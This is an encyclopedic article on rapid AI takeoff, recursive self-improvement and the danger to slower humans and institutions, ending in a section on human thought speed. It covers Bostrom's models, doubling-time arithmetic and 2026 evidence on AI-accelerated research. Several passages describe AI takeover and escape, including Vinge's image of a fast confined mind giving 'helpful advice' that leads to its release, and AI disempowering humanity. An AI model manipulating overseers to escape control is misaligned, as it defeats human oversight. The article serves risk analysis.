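# Rapid takeoff to superintelligence and the danger to slower or less capable actors

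## Rapid takeoff, superintelligence and the actors who could be left behind

A rapid takeoff is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, becoming what is usually called superintelligence, within months or less. Writers have discussed the possibility since the 1950s, and much of the discussion concerns what would happen to those who could not keep pace. People, and the parliaments, companies and armies they run, learn and decide about as fast as they did two generations ago. AI systems that did the research behind better AI systems would not have that limit. Some writers expect the slower side only to fall behind, others expect it to lose control of its own affairs, and others think it could die out. One frequent proposal is to slow the transition. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, called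 for delaying superintelligence to 2040 so that the world could be ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### Superintelligence and its three forms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any mind that thinks far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest", a definition Fitch put to him in an interview in *Letter from Utopia*. A program that beats everyone at chess or drone racing does not qualify, because its advantage is limited to that one activity.

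*Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's post for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes three ways an intellect could exceed ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but so much faster that the outside world seems very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best on problems that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. Bostrom thinks the distinction matters less in the long run, since a superintelligence of any one form could eventually build the other two.

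Digital minds would have physical advantages from the start. Their components could run about ten million times faster than neurons and pass signals to one another about two million times faster. Their owners could also copy them with all their skills intact, edit them easily and, in some designs, let the copies share memories. The gap between digital and human minds could therefore be very large, but its size can't be worked out from these speeds alone, because a program may need many more steps than a brain to reach the same thought.

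The definition of superintelligence does not require wisdom, so a fast-moving actor can ruin itself along with slower ones. Bostrom imagines a huge, well-coordinated organization that can invent almost any technology and run almost any business, yet neglects precautions against disaster, grows explosively for a short time and collapses.

### How fast is a fast takeoff?

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and Bostrom measures its speed in calendar time. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom classes a takeoff as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. A takeoff is rapid if it takes months or less, which includes all of Bostrom's fast class and the quick end of the moderate one. In the book's model, the speed depends on how much effort goes into making the system smarter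 and how hard that is to do.

The classes matter because the length of a takeoff limits what people could do during it. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Bostrom held that a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe, since humanity would have time to coordinate and to solve the alignment problem. This is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A takeoff lasting a few days would be too short to pass a law or finish a safety study.

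It is hard to say when AI reaches human level, so the researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic output instead. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling would likewise come before the first two-year doubling. The research group AI Impacts quotes this test alongside Bostrom's classes.

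Even a slow takeoff, as Christiano defines it, would be fast. At 3% annual growth, an economy takes about 23 years to double. In Christiano's slow takeoff, the world economy doubles in four years, the length of one US presidential term, which requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the 3% rate. Doubling in one year requires 100% growth. The definition sets no minimum wait between the two doublings, so the one-year doubling could begin as soon as the four-year one ended.

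Scott Alexander similarly argues in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* that a takeoff can be continuous and still dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest. The essay discusses researcher Tom Davidson's model, in which AI systems go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. That forecast has no sudden jump, yet a legislature that takes five years to pass a major law would miss the entire transition.

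Output is also an imperfect gauge because it can lag behind the technology. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI improves steadily for years but remains too small a share of the total to move the figures until it is nearly transformative. Output would then jump without a jump in the technology. This is a practical problem for anyone worried about slower actors, because growth statistics could look ordinary through most of the period when a warning would be useful.

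### From Good to Bostrom

The idea predates the terms now used to describe it. In 1951, Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early arguments.

The British mathematician I. J. Good described a mechanism for rapid takeoff in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. In the resulting "intelligence explosion", human intelligence "would be left far behind". The first such machine would be the last invention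 that people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good nevertheless opens the essay by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Nearly thirty years later, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge challenged the clause about docility. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) objected that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. His main analogy came from evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, whereas humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such mental trials at much higher speed would outpace humans in the same way that humans outpace animals.

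Vinge doubted that people could keep a superhuman machine confined. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner, who would have ample time to devise "helpful advice" that happens to lead to release. Vinge called a mind that is human in quality but faster "weakly superhuman". He thought a strongly superhuman mind would differ more profoundly, since a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a single human insight. He predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030.

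Bostrom's book turned these sketches into a model with stages and speeds. It also made a case for delay. If the dangers already present in the world are low, waiting ten years adds little risk and allows more time to prepare for the dangerous step. Bostrom has since given more weight to the case for speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people now alive, some 170,000 of whom die every day. It finds that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most tasks) and then pause briefly before full deployment. Fear of the gap therefore does not always come with opposition to speed, and it did not in Good's essay.

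### Four senses of speed

People who call AI "fast" may mean quite different things by it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (an x-risk, or existential risk, is a danger of human extinction or something comparably final) lists four versions of the claim:

1. AI systems act much faster than the human activity they replace.
2. New AI systems appear much faster than technologies of similar impact did in the past.
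3. AI systems produce other technologies, such as weapons, much faster than people used to.
4. Society changes much faster as a result.

Takeoff in the strict sense is only about how quickly new AI systems appear. The other three can vary independently of it. A trading program can act in microseconds while its abilities stay the same for years, and a highly capable new system can go unused because no hospital or ministry has worked out how to adopt it.

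In a RAND study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society for this reason. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. These estimates are old, but they are 69 years apart, so the respondents evidently expected a long lag between what machines can do and what economies do with them. The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap, since Sarma and colleagues note that framing alone can move such estimates by 10 to 15 years.

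In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. Progress would be uneven, because mathematics and computer science can advance through reasoning and simulation, while particle physics and drug development depend on slow or expensive experiments. Humans are even harder to speed up, and MacAskill and Moorhouse call this mismatch "asymmetric acceleration". They compare it to living through the technological change of 1925 to 2025 with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They argue that the problem is the difference in rates, since history would take the same course in less time if every process sped up equally.

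### Who the slower actors are

A slower actor is any person, institution, country, species or AI system that thinks, decides or grows more slowly than the leading AI systems or their owners. Most writers are thinking of unaided humans, who cannot double the speed of their brains.

Institutions are in some respects slower than the people in them. Grace gives the example of a thief stealing chewing gum from a chain store. An employee can react at once, but the company itself contributes only the procedures it worked out beforehand, which may have taken months or years to design. Bostrom says more generally that organizations run by humans cannot improve faster than human timescales allow.

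Countries and firms without frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of their time, are slower because they lack access to the machines, though their people think as fast as anyone else's. Money, trade or theft could give them that access, but could not make a human brain think as fast as an AI.

Other species are already much less capable than humans and depend on what humans choose to do with land and energy. The literature on takeoff mostly uses them as an analogy for the human future and seldom covers what a takeoff would do to them. This omission matters because there are so many of them.

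Earlier AI systems could also be left behind, since a rapid takeoff would make them obsolete within months of their creation. Vinge supposed that superhuman minds would still use human-equivalent ones as components of larger systems, some with a single-minded dedication that people today would regard as madness. MacAskill and Moorhouse include the rights of digital beings among the questions that an intelligence explosion would force on the world at short notice. It is unclear whether such systems have interests that could be harmed. If they do, Good's proposed rule, which Vinge paraphrases as treating your inferiors as you would wish your superiors to treat you, would apply to humans first.

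The same actor can be ahead of some actors and behind others. The staff of a leading AI company, for example, are far behind the systems in their own data center but far ahead of a government that has no such systems.

### Falling behind, disempowerment and destruction

Warnings about takeoff often combine several harms. One sentence in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, covers job losses, the concentration of power in a few corporations, and the disempowerment or replacement of humanity. These harms differ in severity and probably in likelihood, and a remedy for one may not address another.

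Falling behind is a relative loss, in which the faster side's lead in wealth, knowledge or military strength grows. The slower side may still be better off than before, as a poor country is when it gets a vaccine it could not have invented. Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to influence what happens to them, whether or not anyone attacks them. They might be comfortable but could no longer correct a mistake or refuse a bargain. Destruction means death on the scale of a population or a species.

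A superintelligence might end human existence without hating us, either because its preferences conflict with ours or, as *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, by accident because it does not really care. The astronomer Michael Garrett suggests in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that a system focused on computational efficiency could come to see biological populations as a nuisance because they need energy and space. Garrett also describes how, even without superintelligence, rival groups could build AI into their weapons and set off a nuclear war that destroys both sides.

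In *Composable latent spaces BCIs modular minds* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that a slow takeoff makes it much less likely that a single AI system exterminates humanity, but that people could still dwindle because they cannot compete with the AI systems they have made. If Millidge is right, slowing takeoff alone would replace the risk of a quick disaster with the risk of a gradual one.

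### The argument in four premises

The case for slowing AI down in order to protect the slower side rests on four claims:

1. The passage from human-level AI to superintelligence will be rapid, or at least too fast for people and institutions to adapt.
2. That speed opens a large gap in power between those who have the leading systems, or the systems themselves, and everyone else.
3. The gap harms the slower side, by leaving it behind, disempowering it or destroying it.
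4. Slowing the takeoff narrows the gap, or gives the slower side time to protect itself, at an acceptable cost.

Grace doubted the claim of rapid takeoff while summarizing it, and found Bostrom's case for it, made in a 2014 book, too qualitative to show that AI differs from other technologies. Developers can measure how much AI research is now done by AI systems, which is a better test of the claim.

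The philosopher Toby Ord links the speed of AI progress to power with a simple comparison, summarized in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Under steady progress, a laboratory that starts one year behind stays about one year behind. If progress bends sharply upward, the first laboratory to reach the bend could soon be effectively many years ahead. The comparison applies to rivalry between developers, but much less to the gap between humans and machines, which could eventually grow large even under steady progress.

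The claim of harm depends on what the fast side wants and on whether the slow side had much control to lose. AI Impacts lists the counterargument that deliberate steering may never have done much to help civilizations survive, and adds that AI should speed up the detection of dangers as well as their arrival. Cortese's *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* takes the opposite view and treats inequality itself as the problem to prevent. It proposes keeping humans and machines roughly equal by amplifying human intelligence before each new round of AI improvement. This proposal accepts the first three premises and aims to make the slow side more capable, with any delay to the fast side a by-product.

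A policy of delay depends on the last premise, which requires the delay to apply to every actor near the front. Vinge did not believe it could, because he thought the military and economic advantages of automation were so compelling that a law against it would merely ensure that someone else got it first. A country that slowed down alone would then become one of the slower actors.

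## What makes AI progress accelerate, and how fast it is moving in 2026

A rapid takeoff requires AI progress to accelerate, and the most commonly proposed cause is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. AI companies already use their models in this way. Nobody knows whether the process can keep accelerating by itself or needs ever more people, chips and money just to maintain its pace. Economists and forecasters have tried to answer this with fairly simple models and rather poor data. By their estimates, slower actors could have anywhere from a couple of years to a couple of decades.

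### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compresses the subject into a single equation:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort, weighted by its quality, that people or machines put into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A thousand good engineers will make quick progress on a system with obvious flaws, and slower progress once they have fixed those flaws.

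As long as humans do the work, optimization power grows about as fast as companies can hire and raise money. Bostrom expected this to change at the "crossover," after which most of the optimization power comes from the system itself. Suppose that from then on optimization power is proportional to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount every month. If recalcitrance falls, intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

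Bostrom saw reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. One is overhang, meaning unused hardware, data or ideas that allow a sudden jump once a barrier is removed. For example, a program that works on one machine could spread immediately to thousands of existing machines. But nobody has a good unit for intelligence or recalcitrance, so the equation is more useful for sorting arguments than for predicting dates.

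### Doubling times when AI does all the research

Later writers replaced intelligence with quantities they could at least roughly measure. The usual model assumes that AI systems do all of the research and that compute, the computing power available for training and running them, stays fixed. This leaves only software to improve, though it can improve a great deal. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

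In the model, the level of software, S, is proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power r, so doubling the total research ever done multiplies S by 2^r. The rate of new research effort is proportional to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

To double S, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Meanwhile effort arrives twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling. Dividing the first factor by the second shows that each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the rest go as follows:

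| r | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 | 13 months |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 40 months |
| 0.9 | 4, 4.3, 4.7, 5 | 58 months |
| 0.7 | 4, 5.4, 7.2, 9.8 | almost 18 years |

With r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take less than 14 months. The doublings could not actually continue forever, because chips have physical limits, and r would presumably fall well before software reached them. But the first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take little more than a year. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, so progress gradually slows.

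Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1, but an r below 1 is not necessarily safe. At r = 0.9, progress keeps slowing but still reaches the thousandfold improvement in under five years. The timing also depends on how long the first doubling takes, which is an assumption of the model.

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because automation does not cancel diminishing returns. They also distinguish two terms that many writers use loosely. In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor or chips. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities going to infinity in finite time.

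### One project or a whole economy

The arithmetic is the same whether a single company or the whole world economy runs the loop, but the difference matters a great deal to everyone else. It was a central issue in a 2008 debate between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability", meaning that over weeks or hours one system would become far smarter than anything else around and could soon produce technology that would take humans decades. He argued that the speed of improvement depends on how many good opportunities are within reach, what resources are available to explore them, and how skillfully the system uses those resources. Human scientists have improved their knowledge and methods but still work with the brains that natural selection gave them, while an AI could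 also redesign the part of itself that does the designing. Yudkowsky did not expect the process to be smooth, because a long run of easy improvements could be followed by a stretch where good ones are scarce.

Most critics objected to the word "fast", according to Yudkowsky, whereas Hanson objected to "local". Hanson thought that useful abilities consist mostly of many small innovations, which projects trade and copy from one another. Growth would then spread through an economy, and no single project would outgrow the rest of the world combined. Unaided human workers could still fall behind in Hanson's version, but rival companies and countries would have a way to keep up.

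AI progress up to 2026 partly fits both pictures. It has taken years, and several large companies have contributed to it. But the most capable models now do research inside those companies for months before anyone outside can use them, so progress is also partly local.

### What could slow the loop

Economists have long found that ideas get harder to find: in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research. Cunningham and colleagues note that studies of software and AI algorithms reach a similar conclusion. Existing ideas do not make new ones easy enough to find for progress to accelerate on its own, so any acceleration has to come from the extra research that better AI performs. The doubling model already accounts for this, since r is lower when ideas are harder to find.

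Compute for experiments is a separate problem. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If testing an idea takes a thousand chips for a week, a million AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips. They might reduce the wait by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. The pace of acceleration depends heavily on how well extra researchers can substitute for extra compute, but an attempt to measure this was inconclusive.

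Some algorithms also help only at large scale. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Better algorithms then increase capability only until algorithmic efficiency equals training compute. After that, further improvements add nothing until someone builds more data centers. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. But better models also bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect this second feedback loop to work more slowly than the first.

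Data could run short as well. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) explains why this is less of a problem in mathematics and programming. An AI system can write many problems, keep those whose answers check out and train its successor on them. It can also practice in simulated environments, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did when it mastered chess in four hours. Few other kinds of work are so easy to check; nobody can score a diplomatic negotiation or a ten-year business plan a billion times. Optimists expect automated researchers to solve this by inventing a learning method that needs as little data as people do. Millidge, however, has argued that most of what is called algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

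Some research steps will not go faster however clever the researcher is. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s to describe parallel computers, shows how much such steps limit the overall speedup. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose AI does 90% of a research project 100 times faster, and the rest consists of waiting for training runs and for people to make decisions. The project then goes about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only ten times faster unless someone shortened the remaining tenth.

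Cunningham and colleagues say the same effect could produce a "growth spurt" that then stalls. Suppose the compute needed to train a model is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress is quick until the improved process uses almost no compute, then stalls because AI can't reduce what the other process uses. Progress can also stall when little improvement is possible. For example, chip code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed.

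In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that running more copies of an AI increases research output less than is assumed in many models of takeoff. He finds that extra agents often solve a problem sooner but do little to help them solve harder problems, and that the benefit sometimes levels off completely. He admits that there is less experimental data than he would like. Even if he is right, a lab that reaches the same results sooner still gains time on everyone else.

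### Estimates of the loop's strength

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Under steady growth, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which makes r about 1.

Other estimates of algorithmic progress in the paper would change the result considerably. One puts the gain from all sources at tenfold a year. If research effort still triples each year, that makes r about 2.1. Another study found a gain of 2.5-fold a year for the main phase of training at the largest scales and 1.5-fold at small scales, which would make r about 0.8 and 0.4. These studies do not measure quite the same thing, but using their estimates in the doubling model can produce either a takeoff of about a year or progress that peters out. Research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported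 in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than threefold a year, r is lower than these figures.

An r of about 1 applies to fully automated research, which does not exist yet. For today's research, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers: the return to research, the extra research effort that more capable AI brings, and the extra capability that better algorithms bring. Acceleration can sustain itself only if the product is above 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests. They estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. For acceleration to sustain itself, each added point must raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one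 point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the developer's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. They base this on a report from engineers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that AI made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was hard to distinguish from zero, and a 9% gain compounded 16 times multiplies productivity by roughly four. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. Research also speeds up less than the engineers' tasks do, because labor is only one of its inputs. For both reasons, 9% looks too high. But it is an average over a period in which the benefit of each new model was apparently rising, so the latest points may be worth more than the early ones.

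Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates progress in AI capability from progress in efficiency. More capable AI can do more kinds of research task, while more efficient AI can do more of the tasks it already handles with the same compute. In Tadepalli's model, a self-sustaining acceleration on fixed compute and human labor requires fast progress in both. Capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency progress is right at the threshold. When Tadepalli ran the model many times with values drawn from the plausible ranges, the acceleration occurred in 49% of runs. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all other parameters combined. The near-even result mostly reflects how little anyone outside the AI companies knows about that rate.

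### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The companies hold some of the missing data. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal records. They saw test results for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

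METR estimates that Anthropic's models' scores on the company's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. These estimates cover well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result. METR is less sure about broader and vaguer work.

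METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On a simple reading, Anthropic would have advanced at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR warns that the 80% figure is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

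The staff's own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that employees with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, with good reason. In a METR trial from early 2025, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* (2025), 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but there is no particular reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

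Even if the twelvefold gain for individuals is accurate, the company as a whole could be only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, speeding up 55% of the work twelvefold doubles the overall speed. Anthropic also reports that its contributors now merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's research notes that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual researcher gets done.

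Outsiders cannot check METR's main conclusion because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing exactly what drives the speedup "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026). He also acknowledged a commercial motive. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment more than METR would like, and METR's researchers disagreed about how to interpret what they saw.

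The estimate could be too high or too low. METR notes that its index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where AI improves fastest, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the estimate. But some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has at times understated the models' growing effect on the real world. The estimate also varies with the method and data used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

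Critics have proposed other explanations for the faster progress. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding only partly answers this objection. Training compute did not start growing faster, but it kept growing, so the doubled pace does not prove that the loop would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of the four measures it examined, and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as the others. An invention like this can speed up progress for a while without any self-improvement.

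METR found no significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding because it changed its mind several times as more information came in.

Outsiders could see only part of the acceleration. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models the company had not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that the rate had not changed, apart from one jump. A government that relies on published scores would notice a takeoff late, perhaps by several months.

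In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. *Iron Makes Iron* notes that a few days before METR published its findings, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

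### The case that the loop is too weak

Naam argued in September that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to improve extremely quickly compared with almost any other technology, but he sees diminishing returns at every stage.

He is much more pessimistic about the loop than Cunningham and colleagues, whose figures of 9% and 15% imply that it is too weak by a factor of only about 1.7. The two estimates may be compatible, because Cunningham and colleagues used a fourfold productivity gain that they considered inflated. By their arithmetic, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak would mean that AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the same period. That is believable for the period up to spring 2026, but less so for October if METR's estimate is about right.

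Naam's best evidence comes from inside OpenAI. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, and it was much the same in July as over the first seven months of 2026 as a whole. On METR's coding tests, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours. Naam infers that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest. The comparison is loose because the tasks are different, but it weakens forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks to autonomous research.

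He also cites a chart from Anthropic in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none of them alone. Two months later, METR's interviews confirmed that most of the speedup comes from AI assisting people. The doubling therefore happened without fully autonomous research. The need for people to direct and correct every project might still prevent a much larger speedup, because under Amdahl's law the steps that remain slow limit the overall gain.

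In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Noah Smith summarizes an argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but show that research spending has risen faster, so each unit of progress costs more than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

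This is a good reason to doubt that progress is cheap. But the loop could still sustain itself, because r can exceed 1 even as ideas get harder to find, if research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Past spending went mostly to human labor and chips, so the cost of a unit of progress could fall if AI systems replace the labor. If experiments are the real constraint, Garicano and Imas will probably be right.

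The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the opposite case, which Smith also reports. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, a model solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and has many easy discoveries that nobody has got around to making. The analogy is strongest for tasks such as making code run faster, where a machine can check its own results in minutes, and weaker for choosing which new design should get three months on the largest cluster.

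### Forecasts at the end of 2026

METR's report led many people to shorten their AI timelines. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz relates that after the report, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that a Claude model would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could intervene.

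The AI Futures Project is also at the early end. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI automates its own research and becomes capable of transforming the world less than a year later. Naam reports that the project still expects roughly this future and thinks reality has followed the scenario more closely than it anticipated. He disagrees, because the scenario had AI reliably completing 11-hour tasks by July 2026, while OpenAI's models were managing 15 minutes of real research. Mowshowitz looks instead at Anthropic's overall rate of progress and puts events several months ahead of the scenario. Because they used different measures, both may be right about what they measured.

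Company insiders tend to give slightly later dates. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028 at 60%. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028. In Kwa's simple model from February 2026, AI does 99% of AI research and development around 2032. In an August 2025 study by METR, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute, which combines chips and better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 8%. Both estimates predate the acceleration that METR found and would probably be higher today.

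Most of these forecasts concern the automation of research, the starting point of the doubling model. With Todd's date, a first doubling of four months and an r of 2, software would be a thousand times better by early 2029. With Kwa's date and an r of 0.7, the same improvement would take until about 2050. Growth in compute would bring both dates forward, and bottlenecks would push them back.

In his introduction to Naam's post, Smith doubts that the difference between such paths matters much in practice, because he expects AI in 2040 to look godlike with or without an explosion. He may be right about the eventual size of the gap, but the slower path would give people about two more decades to prepare for it.

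## How events can move too fast for people and institutions to control

Extra time before superintelligence helps only if people can use it to notice problems, decide how to respond and act. Each step takes a while, and people cannot speed them up much. AI systems already work faster than people in some respects, though how much faster depends on the measure.

### Nerves, thoughts and tokens

The fastest nerve fibers in the human body carry signals at about 120 meters per second, but signals between areas of the brain's cortex seem to be much slower. *Connectivity Gradient in the Human Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus* reports an estimate of about 13 meters per second, from surgeries in which researchers stimulated one area of patients' brains and timed the responses in others. The timings were widely scattered, and distance explained less than 5% of the variation. At the estimated speed, a signal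 takes nearly 8 milliseconds to travel ten centimeters. Light in an optical fiber covers about 1,500 kilometers in the same time.

Deliberate thought is slower than even these figures suggest. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates its speed at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. An advanced typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second. Finger speed doesn't explain the limit, because people are about as slow when they are only taking in information. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds, and identifying one arrangement among all the possible ones takes 65 bits, or about 12 bits per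 second. The other activities in the survey, from memorizing cards to reading, range from about 5 to 50 bits per second. The senses take in around a billion bits per second, and nobody knows why we use so little of that.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that the figure counts only information that changes the outcome of a task, not everything the brain does. In typing, for example, it counts which key a person presses but not how hard they press it. This is the relevant measure for an overseer because it limits how quickly a person can direct or correct something.

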